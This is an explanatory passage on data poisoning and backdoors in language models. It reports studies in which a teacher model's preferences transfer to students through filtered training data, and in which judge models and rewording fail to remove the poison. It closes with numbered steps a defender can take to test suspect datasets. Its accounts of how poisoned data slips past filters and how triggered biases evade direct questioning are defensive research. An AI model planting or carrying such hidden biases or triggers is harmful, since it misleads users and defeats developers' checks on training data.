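Students trained on clean answers scored zero in every case. Gemma 4 comes from the same developer as the teacher, but it was the least affected by the Reagan data. Qwen 3 was the most affected by the Reagan data but the least affected by the Catholicism data. A defender who tested only one family with one target could badly misjudge the risk to the others.

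The most likely reason for the transfer is that the filter let some of the meaning through. Feng and colleagues searched the Catholicism data for words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about 1 in 200 examples. When a different model judged a sample, it rejected about half of the examples with such words and 2% of the rest. In a single run with the smallest adapter, students trained on a new dataset filtered by that judge named Catholicism about half as often. If this explanation is right, the data is closer to content poisoning than it looks, with many faint clues instead of a few obvious examples.

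Deleting suspicious examples may leave the dataset harmful. Draganov and colleagues gave a judge model a full description of the attack and its target, Catholicism, and it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. After training on the remaining data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 66% of its answers, compared with 64% when they removed a random tenth of the data. Having another model reword every answer in the training data reduced the rate only to 44%.

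Adding clean data helps against this kind of poisoning. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so what mattered was the share of poisoned examples. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered instead. A plausible reason is that a backdoor's trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so clean text doesn't teach the model anything different about it, while a general preference affects answers of every kind, so each clean answer pulls the model back towards its usual behaviour.

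### Steps for the defender

1. List the models that trained on the dataset or on anything derived from it, and estimate how many planted examples reached each one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) stresses that text extraction and quality filtering determine whether planted web text ends up in a training corpus at all. If a dataset contains 500 planted documents and a developer's filters removed 80% of them, that developer's model trained on about 100.

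2. Find out whether a model wrote the suspect data, and which one. Models built on the same base are the most urgent to check, including those that other companies have fine-tuned and renamed. If the data is ordinary prose, or shows the behaviour openly, every family needs checking.

3. Fine-tune several models on the suspect data, and train a matching copy of each on clean data in the same format. The set should include the target's own base model, the base of the model that wrote the data if anyone knows it, and at least two other families. For documents planted in a pretraining corpus, continuing the training of a published checkpoint takes far less compute than starting again, and Souly and colleagues used this approach with Pythia.

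4. Repeat the test with different training settings. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 25,800 number lists. When they updated all the parameters, the model named cats 3% of the time. When they trained only the smallest possible low-rank adapter, a compact add-on that leaves the original parameters fixed, it named them 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both approaches transferred the preference strongly.

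5. Test with possible triggers as well as ordinary prompts. Asking models directly about their preferences raised suspicion about all of Draganov and colleagues' models with an unconditional bias, against 30% for a clean model. It worked much less well on models that showed the bias only after a trigger.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the data is safe, even when the test includes the right base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for kangaroos didn't transfer to Qwen 2.5 7B, but Feng and colleagues later got it to transfer in both of their runs, using the smallest adapter and a carefully chosen learning rate. Tests on small models can also miss effects on larger ones. When Draganov and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on data favouring 30 public figures, the largest model shifted towards more of those figures than either of the smaller models did.

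A test with too few runs can miss the effect. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, 19% of students beat every control when the Pythia models differed in both starting parameters and data order. At that rate, five independent runs would have a 35% chance of all missing the effect, and it would take 15 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

If the target model is available to the defender, they should test it directly, whatever the results on other models. If it isn't, the model's developer can compare it with a checkpoint from before it trained on the suspect data, or retrain it without that data.
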